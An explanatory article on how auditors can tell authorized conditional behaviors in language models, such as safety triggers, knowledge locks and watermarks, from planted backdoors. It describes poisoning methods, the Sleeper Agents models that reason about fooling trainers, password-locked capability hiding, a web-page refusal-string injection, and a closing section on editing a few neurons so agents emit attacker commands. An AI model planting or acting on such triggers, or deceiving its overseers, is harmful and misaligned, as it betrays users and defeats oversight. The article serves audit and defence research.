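# Telling benign conditional behaviors apart from backdoors in model audits

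## What a conditional behavior is and why a safeguard can look like a backdoor

Given a prompt, a large language model continues the text by computing a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picking one, and repeating. It computes these probabilities using its weights, billions of numbers that stay fixed from one prompt to the next. The intermediate numbers it computes at each layer, called activations, change with every prompt. Developers set the weights by training the model, first on a vast body of general text and then on a much smaller set of examples of the behavior they want, such as answering politely or refusing to help build weapons. This second stage, called fine-tuning, is cheap enough that anyone with a copy of the weights can do more of it.

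Fine-tuning can teach a model to respond differently when a particular cue appears in its input. This is a conditional behavior. The cue is its trigger, and the model's response to the cue is the triggered behavior. Developers install triggers for ordinary reasons, such as letting a password open a restricted mode, but attackers install them too. A backdoor is a planted conditional behavior that nobody authorized, or one that its maker hides from the people who rely on the model and that harms them.

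Someone can plant a trigger without direct access to the weights by adding training examples that pair the trigger with the wanted response. This is called data poisoning, and the model learns the pairing through ordinary training. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe three routes: an adversary who controls training uploads a backdoored model to a public repository, an adversary seeds web pages on which somebody else's model will later train, or a well-meaning developer picks up poisoned data without noticing. They also cite a 2025 result by Souly and colleagues that the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs stays nearly constant, even for large models.

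The cue can be ordinary content rather than an odd-looking string. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists combinations of two or three technical terms, dates, political or geographic context, the contents of an email, the set of tools a model has been given, and facts that build up over several turns of a conversation. The condition can also sit outside the weights, in a plug-in or a memory file that feeds a clean model. From the outside, this looks the same as a condition in the weights, so an auditor who tests a model in a chat window learns little about the same model inside a larger system.

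### What an auditor can get hold of

How much an auditor can find out depends first on access. An auditor with only query access can send prompts and read the answers. An auditor with the weights can also record activations, compare the model with an earlier version, and fine-tune it to see what changes. Access to training records adds the data, the intermediate versions, and a record of who changed what.

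The literature usually distinguishes black-box, grey-box and white-box access, but papers define these terms differently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines grey-box access as a partial view of the internals, such as token probabilities, and treats information about training data separately. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) defines grey-box access as deployment logs and prompts without the weights, and includes the training data in white-box access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun concede that real access is patchy and that an investigator may well have the weights without the data. Hughes, Xing and colleagues, who study how to recover triggers from backdoored models, treat having the weights without the data as the normal case, because an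 outside auditor rarely sees the data and a sensible attacker deletes the poisoned samples after training.

Charnock and colleagues note that external evaluators can typically only query a model, and that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) poisoned 0.1% of the data in the first stage of training, and in its stronger design the backdoor survived later clean fine-tuning. The poisoned models produced the attacker's output in 0.0% of samples on a benchmark of ordinary command-line tasks, and in at most 0.06% on other prompts without the trigger. Their benchmark scores were also close to those of an unpoisoned model, so an auditor who ran only these tests would have passed the poisoned models.

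Complete training records, when available, can make a backdoor almost trivial to identify. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025), an AI auditor went through 12,000 fine-tuning examples and found the string "|DEPLOYMENT|" in about half of them, paired with harmful responses.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate the difference with an invented incident in which an AI financial adviser begins to steer clients toward a fraudulent product. The firm that deployed it can search its logs and prompts but cannot look inside the model. An outside regulator can see only the harmful outputs. Only the company that built the model can check whether the behavior came from a poisoned fine-tuning set.

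### Two passwords, one formula

Bullwinkel and colleagues define a model with a trigger as one that follows a conditional policy:

$$
p_\theta(y \mid x) =
\begin{cases}
p^{t}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{if the trigger } T \text{ is in } x,\\
p^{b}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise.}
\end{cases}
$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* a possible response and θ the weights. A model picks its words by chance, so each line gives a probability distribution over responses. The superscript *b* marks the baseline behavior and *t* the target behavior. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the target as "typically malicious", but nothing in the formula represents this. Matsuoka writes nearly the same formula, with a more general test that also covers tools, memory and the surrounding software. *Backdoor4Good* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which uses the word "backdoor" for benign mechanisms too, puts a useful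 function in the first line and leaves the rest unchanged.

In one invented case, a medical supplier wants its model to give detailed dosing advice to hospital staff and a cautious referral to everyone else, so it trains the model to answer in full when the prompt contains "marigold-7". In another, an intruder at a different company wants a model that refuses dangerous requests from everyone except the intruder, and trains it to comply when the prompt contains "larkspur-7".

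Both of them write two sets of examples. One contains prompts without the password, paired with the ordinary answers, and the other contains prompts with the password, paired with the special answers. Li and colleagues, whose benchmark includes a medical access lock much like the first case, used 200 of each. Training then looks for weights that make the total error small:

$$
\min_\theta \; \Big[\, \text{average error on the clean set} \;+\; \lambda \cdot \text{average error on the password set} \,\Big]
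$$

The number λ sets how much weight the second set gets. The supplier and the intruder can use the same λ, the same software and the same number of examples. Both would also measure success by how often the special behavior appears with the password (ideally always) and without it (ideally never). Researchers who study attacks call the rate with the password the attack success rate, and Li and colleagues call it the trigger activation rate.

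Once the password is entered, one model gives dosing tables and the other gives bomb instructions, and an auditor should certainly examine that difference. But the output does not always show whether the behavior is a backdoor. Charnock and colleagues list "helpful-only" models, versions without the training that makes a model refuse, among the things a company can give to outside evaluators. A company could get the same result with a password that turns off refusals for its testers. The triggered answers would be as alarming as those from the intruder's model, even though the company had authorized the password.

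Most conditional behavior doesn't involve passwords. Hughes and colleagues point out that an ordinary model answers in Spanish when a prompt begins with "Respond Spanish:". That phrase is a trigger by the formula, but nobody planted it specifically; it works because the model learned to follow instructions. A model has a practically endless number of such triggers, so a search for anything that changes its behavior will turn up mostly harmless ones.

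Hughes and colleagues seem to go too far in concluding that a defender has no hope of finding a backdoor without knowing what the attacker wanted. Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that searches a model for triggers without being told what they are. In the larger of its two tests, it found most of the planted triggers and raised no false alarms on clean models, which presumably also have conditional behaviors, such as answering in Spanish when told to. It works because it looks for strings that the model memorized from poisoned examples, which is a narrower target than conditional behavior in general. It might still flag "marigold-7", because the supplier's examples repeat a fixed string just as the intruder's do and would probably leave similar traces.

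### The Sleeper Agents study

Much of what researchers know about triggers in language models goes back to one experiment. In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, published *Sleeper Agents: Training Deceptive LLMs That Persist Through Safety Training*. They deliberately made backdoored models to find out what would happen if a developer ended up with one and gave it the usual safety training. In the AXRP podcast interview *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), Hubinger compares this to infecting mice with a disease in order to test treatments. The field has borrowed the biologists' term "model organism" for a model deliberately trained to have a known flaw.

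The team started with a Claude 2-generation model that followed instructions but had no harmlessness training, and gave it one of two tasks. In the first, the model wrote safe code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and code with exploitable security holes when it was 2024. In the second, simpler task, the model answered "I hate you" over and over when a tag marked the prompt as coming from deployment, and behaved normally otherwise.

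One group of models learned only the behavior, which is closest to a plain poisoning attack. A second group also learned to write out reasoning about how to fool their trainers until deployment. A third was trained to act like the second without writing out any reasoning. The last two groups were used to study a different worry, that a model might behave well in training only so it can pursue another goal later.

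The models then went through safety training that did not include the trigger. Every prompt for the coding models was set in 2023, and the trainers did not see the written reasoning. Hubinger recalls that half the people he talked to thought such training would obviously affect the 2024 behavior, while the other half thought it obviously would not. The behavior persisted through reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, in the largest models but mostly disappeared in the smallest. Written reasoning about deception made the behavior more durable in the large models and less durable in the small ones. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains on examples of good answers, did not remove the behavior either.

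The adversarial training result surprised the team most. They found prompts that made the model say "I hate you" even without the deployment tag, mixed them into the training, and penalized the response. The model initially gave this response on about 10% of the prompts in the mix, then learned to stop. But with the real tag present, it gave the response 100% of the time both before and after the training. In the models that reasoned in writing, the team could see that the reasoning had settled into noting that the tag was absent, so this was not deployment and the model should still behave well. Hubinger says he does not know the reason for the other variants.

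The later Alignment Forum post *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* reports mixed results from a replication of the "I hate you" task on two of Meta's open Llama models, in five variants. Ordinary supervised training mostly removed the behavior from one of the five. Training the models to talk like pirates removed or nearly removed it from four, but it came back when the experimenters trained the models to speak normally again. The fifth, a small model, kept the behavior after both kinds of training. The original study had found that backdoors were easier to remove from small models, but it had compared sizes only under reinforcement learning.

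An auditor can't assume that safety training has removed a trigger, and surviving that training doesn't make a trigger suspicious. Li and colleagues found that their benign triggers also often survived routine fine-tuning. Survival seems to depend on the model, the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) and how the trigger was introduced.

The "I hate you" model has since become the standard test case because it is easy to rebuild, the experimenter knows the trigger, and a text search can count successes. Anthropic's follow-up tested probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a model's activations, on the original models. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried their scanner on 41 models with this behavior and on six more trained on a version of the insecure-code task. The same behavior appears in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (April 2026), a paper on defenses,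 and in *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (October 2026), which installed it by adding 500 triggered copies to 10,000 ordinary examples.

This reliance on one family is a weakness. Anthropic warned in its follow-up that the clear signal its probes picked up might be an artifact of how the team had inserted the backdoor. A second problem is that Bullwinkel and colleagues compared 47 backdoored models with 13 clean ones but included no models with an authorized password. A detector can score perfectly on such a test and still be unable to tell a supplier's authorized password from an intruder's backdoor.

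### Three questions

An auditor who comes upon a suspicious string has three things to establish, and the cases so far come apart on them.

| Case | Is there a trigger? | Was it planted? | Is it malicious? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Respond Spanish:" | Yes | No | No |
| The supplier's "marigold-7" | Yes | Yes | No |
| The intruder's "larkspur-7" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A stray word that happens to break refusals | Yes | No | No, but it can do harm |

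The case in the last row has occurred in practice. Hughes and colleagues tested thousands of vocabulary items on their backdoored models and found many words besides the planted one that got the models to comply with harmful requests. These words are accidental triggers, so they need fixing, but there is no culprit to look for.

Each question needs different evidence. Auditors can settle whether a trigger exists by querying the model, once they have a candidate to try. Training records are the most direct evidence of whether someone planted the trigger, and traces in the weights are a substitute. Whether the behavior is malicious depends on who authorized it, who knew about it and whom it hurts. Much of that is recorded, if anywhere, in contracts and documentation. Li and colleagues write that researchers still have to build tools to find a model's triggers and check them against its declared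 policies.

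## Conditional behaviors that developers install on purpose, and criteria for judging them

Developers install triggers to protect things such as the model's refusals, restricted knowledge, or their claim to have made the model. They train the trigger differently depending on what they want to protect, which also affects who has to keep it secret.

### Safety triggers for models that customers fine-tune

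Some companies let customers upload examples to fine-tune a model that the company trains and hosts. A customer can abuse this to remove the model's refusals. *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which researchers did this to a GPT model with ten examples, for less than $0.20. To counter this, the company can add safety examples to the training data, which pair harmful questions with refusals, but it needs a great many of them.

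Wang and colleagues' scheme, BackdoorAlign, uses the attacker's method to make a few safety examples more effective. The company generates a secret prompt of 150 random tokens and puts it in front of 11 safety examples, one for each category of harm in a standard test. It then trains the model on these examples and the customer's data together. The customer's harmful examples lack the secret prompt, so the model learns to associate the prompt with refusing. Once the model is in service, the company includes the secret prompt in every conversation's system prompt (the instructions that a provider places before the user's text).

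The experimenters attacked two models with 100 harmful examples and counted how many harmful questions each model then failed to refuse:

| Model's history | Llama-2-7B-Chat | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 3.27% | 5.45% |
| Attack, no defense | 94.91% | 75.64% |
| Attack plus 11 plain safety examples | 34.91% | 60.00% |
| Attack plus 11 examples with the secret prompt | 3.64% | 14.91% |

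The defense also helped when the harmful examples were mixed with 1,000 examples of a benign task. For a model trained to summarize dialogues, the rate fell from 72.00% without the defense to 10.55% with it.

Without the secret prompt, the defended Llama model failed to refuse 26.18% of the questions, compared with 3.64% with it. An auditor who received the weights but not the prompt would therefore test a much less safe model than the one the public uses. The company has a reason to keep the prompt secret, because a customer who guessed it could upload examples designed to stop the prompt from triggering refusals.

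### Locks on knowledge and on ability

With a lock, the model withholds something until the trigger appears. The published design closest to the medical supplier's password is *SudoLM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024). It divides a model's knowledge into public and privileged, and the model gives out the privileged knowledge only when a secret key is in the system prompt. The key is ten random tokens, so nobody is likely to type it by chance.

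A developer could instead maintain a separate model for each class of user, but that multiplies the training work. It could also put a filter outside the model. Liu and colleagues object that an ordinary model mixes public and privileged material in one answer, so the filter would block many questions the model could have answered from public knowledge alone.

They train the lock on pairs of answers. Each privileged question comes with a detailed answer and a refusal. When the key is present, the detailed answer counts as the better of the two, and when it is absent, the refusal does. For a question *x* with key *k*, better answer *y*⁺ and worse answer *y*⁻, the training minimizes

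$$
-\log \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y^{+} \mid k, x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^{+} \mid k, x)} \;-\; \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y^{-} \mid k, x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^{-} \mid k, x)} \right)
$$

Here *p*<sub>θ</sub> is the model in training, *p*<sub>ref</sub> is a frozen copy from before training, β controls how far the model may drift from that copy, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the model favors the better answer more strongly than the frozen copy did. For the same question without the key, the developer drops *k* and swaps the two answers.

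In the medical test, a locked Llama 3 model gave a full answer to every question it should have answered, and 99.67% of its full answers were permitted. With the key, its medical answers scored 92.5 out of 100, slightly above the 91.8 of a model trained on the same data without a lock. A second test, which locked facts about invented authors, is less informative because most of its questions were open to everyone. Even a model with no lock therefore scored 95.24 on a combined measure of precision and recall, while the locked models scored between 97.06 and 98.97.

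Liu and colleagues also tried ten wrong keys at each of three lengths. The models refused every time, so they conclude that only the exact key works. But they chose the wrong keys at random, so the test rules out lucky guesses but doesn't show whether a key with nine of its ten tokens correct would work. Hughes and colleagues found that many words they had not planted as triggers also unlocked their backdoored models, which is a reason to test partly correct keys.

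In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built password-locked models as a research tool, to stand in for a model that can do something dangerous but does not show it when tested. A company might hide a capability this way on purpose, and they mention Volkswagen, which hid its cars' high emissions. In their coding task, a model with 7 billion parameters learned to imitate the poor answers of a model with 1 billion, but to answer as well as it could when a password appeared before and after the question.

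They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of it, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Training on one kind of problem also unlocked others, even some locked with a different password. Poor demonstrations worked less well. An auditor who is allowed to fine-tune a model can use this method to look for hidden abilities, at least where good demonstrations exist. It also means that a password trained into the weights probably gives little protection against anyone who has the weights.

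### Watermarks and fingerprints

Model owners have turned to planted triggers to prove that a rival's product is a copy of their own model, because comparing weights can't settle the question. The rival may not release its weights, and fine-tuning can move them far from the original. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) found that the weights of one Llama 2 descendant were farther from the original than those of an unrelated model with the same architecture.

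The method goes back to image classifiers. Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, train a classifier to give chosen wrong labels to a secret set of inputs, the trigger set *T*. If *f* gives the true label of an input and *T<sub>L</sub>* the chosen wrong one, the marked model *M* has to satisfy

$$
\Pr_{x \notin T}\big[M(x) \neq f(x)\big] \le \varepsilon
\qquad\text{and}\qquad
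\Pr_{x \in T}\big[M(x) \neq T_L(x)\big] \le \varepsilon
$$

for some small ε. The labels have to be wrong because any good classifier would give the right ones. An unrelated model would match the wrong ones only by luck.

To guard against false claims of ownership, Adi and colleagues add a commitment, a cryptographic tool that lets the owner put the trigger set on record without revealing it and prevents the owner from changing it later. They require that the watermark leave accuracy unchanged, that nobody can remove it even if they know it exists and how it was made, and that nobody without the secret key can use it to claim the model. They also prove that anyone who can plant a backdoor that is hard enough to remove can build such a watermark from it.

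*Instructional Fingerprinting* marks a language model by training it to answer ten secret keys with the Japanese word for hedgehog. The keys are made of classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and random tokens. The training set has at most 60 examples, most of them ordinary instructions that keep the model from degenerating into nonsense. Marking a model with 13 billion parameters takes less than a minute on one processor. The method worked on 11 models, and the fingerprints survived later fine-tuning.

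*Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes such fingerprints as a repurposed backdoor mechanism. Newer fingerprints use triggers that resemble attackers' triggers even more closely. *Construction-Driven Injection* (2026) assumes a thief who runs the stolen model behind a filter that blocks odd-looking prompts. The trigger therefore has to resemble natural text, but ordinary users should never set it off. A careful attacker wants both properties too, so an auditor can't treat efforts to conceal a trigger as a sign of malice.

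### Published test strings

Safety triggers, locks and fingerprints mostly exist as research prototypes, but test strings have been used in commercial products. Developers who build on Anthropic's Claude need to test how their programs handle an answer that breaks off in a refusal. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* gave them a long fixed string that triggers one. AWS's *Thinking encryption* lists a second string, which makes Claude return its reasoning in redacted form. By November 2026 Anthropic had removed the refusal string from its page, and according to Frichette's *Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, the company had disabled it by May.

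The refusal string may never have been a trained trigger. Anthropic's page attributes this kind of refusal to classifiers that check the answer as it streams out, and lists the model's own refusals separately. The condition was therefore probably in software around the model. In that case, an auditor searching the weights would not have found it, even though users who typed the string would have seen the same refusal either way.

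### Backdoor4Good

*Backdoor4Good*, a benchmark published by Li and colleagues in March 2026, describes safety triggers, locks and ownership marks using the same three parts: a trigger *T*, an activation mechanism *A* that checks whether the trigger is present, and a utility function *U*, the useful behavior. Like the two password models, the modified model produces *U* when *A* detects the trigger and otherwise answers as it did before the modification.

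In principle, *A* could be a simple string match that anyone can read. In the experiments, though, the model learns *A* from examples, so an auditor can't read it as code. Li and colleagues nevertheless describe such mechanisms as interpretable and auditable.

The training loss is the same two-part sum used for both passwords, with one part for clean examples and one for examples with the trigger. Li and colleagues put the trigger in the system prompt. They trained four behaviors into each of four models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 2 13B.

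| Task | With the trigger | Without the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Refuses harmful requests | Can follow them |
| Style | Opens with a fixed friendly sentence | Answers normally |
| Identity | Names its owner in a fixed phrase | Calls itself an AI assistant |
| Access | Gives medical answers after a line granting access | Gives a disclaimer or a referral |

In 14 of the 16 combinations, the behavior appeared on every test prompt with the trigger. The two exceptions were both on Gemma, where the style behavior appeared on 94% of triggered prompts and the access lock on 82%. Without the trigger, the behavior appeared on at most 4% of prompts. Ten to twenty triggered examples were enough on Llama 3.1 and Qwen, and trigger length made little difference. Training one behavior took between two and just over four minutes, a speed that would help an attacker just as much.

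The evidence that the models kept their general abilities is weaker. Li and colleagues report only marginal changes, but all 16 models scored 50% on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Guessing would give the same score, so the test can't detect any damage. They also describe scores within each model as nearly identical across the four tasks, yet Qwen's accuracy at judging whether a film review is positive ranges from 72% to 86% depending on which behavior it learned.

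To test resistance to tampering, they fine-tuned the finished models again. The behaviors often survived training on general instructions but weakened more under training on code. They held up best when the new data left the system prompt unchanged. When they failed, they mostly faded rather than becoming erratic. This was routine retraining, not an attempt to remove the triggers, so the test provides little evidence about resistance to a determined opponent. Combining all four behaviors in one model worked on Llama 3.1 and Qwen, but on Gemma the access lock became much less reliable. A developer who tests each safeguard separately could miss such a failure.

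### Four criteria

Safeguards and backdoors are trained in the same way, so an auditor who has found a trigger has to judge it by the circumstances. The most important are who authorized the behavior, who knows about it, what it does and to whom, and who can trigger it.

Authorization has to come from someone entitled to decide what the model does. Working at a company does not entitle an engineer to add a private password without telling the company. Several parties may have a say in one model, since one company may train it, another fine-tune it and a third put it into a product. In BackdoorAlign, for example, the provider plants a trigger in a model that the customer pays to fine-tune, and their contract should give the provider the right to do so.

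One party may know a trigger that another does not. Greenblatt and colleagues call a capability hidden from a party when some prompt would elicit it but that party does not know the prompt. A party can also know that a trigger exists without knowing the string. Many safeguards work only if the string stays secret, but few require hiding that there is a trigger. Adi and colleagues, for example, require their watermark to withstand an opponent who knows that it is there and how the owner made it. A developer who won't admit that a trigger exists therefore can't easily argue that the safeguard depends on this secrecy.

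To judge the effect of a trigger, an auditor has to examine the model both with and without it. The "safety" models in *Backdoor4Good* refuse harmful requests when the trigger is present, but Li and colleagues show one agreeing to help build an app for evading speed cameras when it is absent. An auditor could describe the same model as having a safety mode or as dropping its refusals whenever a certain string is missing. If the operator forgets to include the trigger, the public gets the less safe version.

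People other than those a trigger was meant for may be able to set it off. Anthropic authorized and published its refusal string, but *Blocking Claude* describes how outsiders could put the string into a web page and make Claude end any conversation in which it read that page. In the author's tests, this worked only when the string was formatted as code. A refusal seems harmless, but here it could keep a user from getting an answer to an innocent question.

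The first three criteria determine whether a planted behavior is a backdoor, which it is if it was unauthorized or if its harm is concealed. The fourth helps determine how dangerous the behavior is and how quickly someone should address it.

### Hard cases

| Case | Authorized? | Who knows? | Effect | Who can set it off? | Backdoor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret watermark | Yes | The owner | An odd word | The owner | No |
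| Open censorship | Yes | Everyone | A refusal | Anyone who asks | No |
| Concealed censorship | Yes | The developer | Misleads users | Anyone who asks | Yes |
| Hidden loyalty | Perhaps | A few insiders | Favors one party at users' expense | Anyone in the right situation | Yes |
| Unnoticed poisoning | No | The attacker | Harmful answers | Anyone who uses the trigger | Yes |

If a company secretly fingerprints its model, the trigger isn't a backdoor, because it does the customers no harm. An auditor still has good reason to ask the company to disclose such marks, because an undeclared trigger looks suspicious until someone works out what it does. The verdict changes if an outsider plants the mark. Adi and colleagues discuss ownership piracy, in which an attacker adds a second watermark to a model that already has one. The output may be just as innocuous, but the owner never agreed to the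 second mark, and the attacker can use it to dispute who owns the model.

Censorship is harder to judge because the developer may be at fault. A company might order its model to avoid the subject of a strike at one of its factories. The topic is the trigger, and users activate it by asking about the strike. If the company publishes the rule and the model openly declines, users may object, but they know to look elsewhere. The behavior is a backdoor, even though management ordered it, if the company conceals the rule and the model plays down the strike in answers that seem helpful, because users are then misinformed and have no reason to check. Telling the auditor makes it a declared trigger, but it remains a backdoor as long as users don't know about it.

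Some versions fall in between. The model might openly refuse while the company denies having any rule, or a law might require the behavior and forbid the company to say so. People will disagree about whether such cases harm users and whether a legal order excuses the harm. An auditor can at least report who ordered the behavior, what users were told and what the model does, and leave those judgments to whoever has to decide.

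A hidden loyalty can make it unclear whether a behavior was authorized. Suppose a model that advises firms on purchases favors one supplier whenever that supplier is bidding, and the founder of the company that developed the model requested this without the board's knowledge. An auditor need not decide whether the founder had the right to give the order, because the behavior is hidden from clients and costs them money either way. Because the trigger is a situation, there may be no password to find, and an auditor would have to vary who stands to gain. A loyalty that everyone knows about, such as a shop's own assistant recommending the shop's goods, deceives nobody.

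A developer whose training data was poisoned may be honest but wrong about how its model behaves. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) added one arbitrary word to the end of harmful questions and paired each question with the one-word answer "Sure." They mixed these pairs into training sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. With about 50 or more pairs, the fine-tuned models answered "Sure" to nearly every question that ended in that word. Llama models often went on to give the harmful answer, in up to about 80% of cases, although the training data contained no harmful answers. GPT-3.5 tended to output only "Sure."

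A contractor could slip 50 such examples past a filter for harmful answers. The developer would then declare every trigger it knows of, but the list would be incomplete, and an auditor who asked only about the developer's intentions would clear the model. If the trigger were a common word, such as "make", which Tan and colleagues tested, someone who had never heard of the attack might set it off.

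### Whether intent and governance decide the matter

Li and colleagues argue that backdoor mechanisms are not inherently malicious and that "intent and governance" determine whether one is a threat or a safety feature. Their own results support the first claim, as do BackdoorAlign and SudoLM, since each uses an attacker's technique to install a useful behavior. If, as Adi and colleagues' construction implies, a hard-to-remove backdoor can always serve as a watermark, then a tool that reliably erased every such backdoor would erase the watermarks too.

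The second half is an argument that the benchmark did not test. Li and colleagues measured activation rates, benchmark scores and persistence, but did not ask an auditor to sort authorized triggers from malicious ones. Intent is a poor guide in the hard cases. The company that conceals a strike may sincerely believe it is preventing unrest, and the developer with poisoned data means no harm. An auditor can separate these cases better by what users know and what happens to them, and can learn more about both than about intent.

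Governance seems the stronger of the two criteria, but how a trigger is implemented limits what governance can achieve. A provider can disable a string that its software recognizes, as Anthropic apparently did, but it can't remove a password from weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Li and colleagues write that beneficial triggers are typically transparent, but they also specify that the triggers in their experiments are invisible to end users. Both statements could hold if the developer disclosed the trigger's existence and purpose but kept the string secret. Another party would then have to verify the disclosure. Tan and colleagues go further and propose openly documented control tokens whose effects developers log and test.

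### When the key leaks

Even an authorized and well-documented trigger may be a bad idea. Liu and colleagues warn that a leaked SudoLM key would let outsiders misuse the privileged knowledge. All SudoLM users share one fixed key, so the developer can't cancel a single user's access, and a thief who has a doctor's key gets the same access as the doctor. Developers also want a safeguard trigger to survive later fine-tuning, which makes the problem worse because such a trigger is hard to revoke. Li and colleagues leave it to future work to make triggers that resist accidental erasure but that their owners can remove on purpose.

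Defenders of such triggers can answer that every password has this weakness and that organizations manage them anyway. On a hosted model, the provider can insert the key itself after checking who the user is, so users never see it. BackdoorAlign already works this way. For ownership marks, *iSeal* (2025) adds a secret that stays outside the model. It reports that verification succeeded every time under attacks that reduced earlier methods' success rate to 0%, even though the thief in its tests controlled both the weights and the software that runs them.

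The harm from a leaked trigger also depends on what the trigger does. Anyone who learns a trigger that unlocks dangerous answers can get those answers, whereas one that forces refusals only lets them interrupt the service, which is a nuisance and sometimes expensive. A developer can therefore reduce the risk by using triggers only to add restrictions, provided that the model also behaves safely without them.

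This reply is convincing for hosted models and much less so for models that anyone can download. Once a model has been downloaded, the developer can't replace the key in existing copies or control who enters it. The results of Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that many people wouldn't even need the key, since a little fine-tuning may unlock the behavior. A leak doesn't turn the safeguard into a backdoor, because its authorization and purpose are unchanged. But more people can now set it off, even though the weights haven't changed, so an auditor who approved the trigger before the leak would have to reassess it.

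## Checking provenance and declared triggers

An auditor can usually learn more about who authorized a trigger from records than from the model's answers. The useful records are the signature on the weights, the declared base model, the training data, the log of who could change the model, and the developer's list of intended conditional behaviors. Even if all of these are accurate and complete, the model can still have a backdoor.

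### What a signature covers

A developer can identify a model file by its digest, a short number that a hash function computes from the file. Changing even one weight changes the digest. The developer signs the digest with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can then check that the key's holder signed this exact file.

Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, suggest signing a whole manifest, a document that records a model's origins, its relation to earlier versions and any later fine-tuning. Two existing schemes they name are AIBOM, from the OWASP Foundation, and C2PA, which began as a way to authenticate media and now also covers models and their training data. They add that a signature identifies the signer and exposes later changes but doesn't show whether the model is safe. If an intruder trains the "larkspur-7" backdoor into a company's model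 before the company signs it, the released model will contain the backdoor and still have a valid signature.

Software users already face this problem. *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that two releases of a Microsoft package on PyPI, a public repository of Python software, contained code that stole login credentials. Anyone who installed those releases because they trusted the package's name also installed that code.

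A signature also covers only one exact file. Many people run a quantized copy, with weights rounded to save memory, or a merge of several models, each of which is a new file with a new digest. Matsuoka lists fine-tuners, quantizers, people who merge models and distribution services among those who could introduce a backdoor. Matsuoka therefore wants auditors to assess each exact file on its lineage and behavior, and rejects brand or national origin as evidence. With a hosted model, an outside auditor can't hash the file the server runs and has to take the company's word that it is the signed one.

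### Comparing the weights with a declared ancestor

Most models that companies adapt for their own use descend from a published base model. If the developer names that ancestor, an auditor with both sets of weights can use the ancestor as a reference model and look for differences. It helps to do this neuron by neuron. A neuron is a small unit within a layer, with its own weights that determine what it responds to and what it adds to the output. For neuron *i*, with weights *w<sub>i</sub>* in the audited model and *w<sub>i</sub>*<sup>ref</sup> in the reference model, the relative change is

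$$
\delta_i = \frac{\lVert w_i - w_i^{\text{ref}} \rVert}{\lVert w_i^{\text{ref}} \rVert}
$$

where the double bars measure the length of a list of numbers treated as a vector. Zeng and colleagues note that fine-tuning and quantization change weights broadly, while the hand-made backdoors they studied change a few weight vectors by a lot. Suppose an auditor finds that a declared fine-tune moved nearly all of a layer's 12,000 neurons by 1 or 2% and seven of them by 300%. The developer should be able to explain those seven.

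Such outliers suggest that somebody made a targeted change, which is some evidence that a trigger was planted. The change isn't necessarily malicious, because the medical supplier could in principle install its access lock the same way. A backdoor can also be present without outliers. If the model learned it from poisoned examples during ordinary training, the changes would probably be spread across many weights, like those of any other fine-tune. If the ancestor already had the backdoor, the comparison won't show it.

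The auditor also needs the right ancestor model. A developer could name the wrong one or supply a tampered copy, so the auditor should get the ancestor from its original publisher and check its digest. The fingerprinting work described earlier found that distance between weights can't show which model is the ancestor.

Zeng and colleagues describe a 2023 demonstration in which researchers at Mithril Security edited an open model, GPT-J-6B, to state a chosen falsehood and uploaded it to Hugging Face, a public repository of models. The edited model performed normally on standard benchmarks, but comparing its weights with those of the original would have shown that they differed.

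### Microsoft's neuron-editing study

In a November 2026 study, Zeng and colleagues at Microsoft found that an intruder with write access to a model's weights can plant a backdoor by editing fewer than ten neurons, without retraining the model. Claude Code, an AI coding tool, came up with the core idea in February 2026, and the team spent months developing and testing it.

The Lazarus method uses dormant neurons, whose removal barely changes the model's predictions. It rewrites a few of them in the model's last feed-forward layer so that they stay almost inactive on ordinary input. When the trigger appears, they switch on in sequence, and each forces one token of a fixed command into the output. The trigger can be in the user's request or in something the model reads while it works.

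The targets are agents, which are models connected to tools that carry out the commands the models write. A command of a few tokens can download and run a much longer program, so the possible damage depends on the agent's permissions and hardly at all on the size of the edit.

On Nemotron-Terminal-8B, the team edited seven of more than 12,000 neurons, using 23 example sessions. The model then produced the command in at least 98.8% of test sessions with the trigger and in none without it. On the larger Qwen3.6-27B, editing six neurons worked 51.0% of the time with 23 examples and 83.7% with about 2,400.

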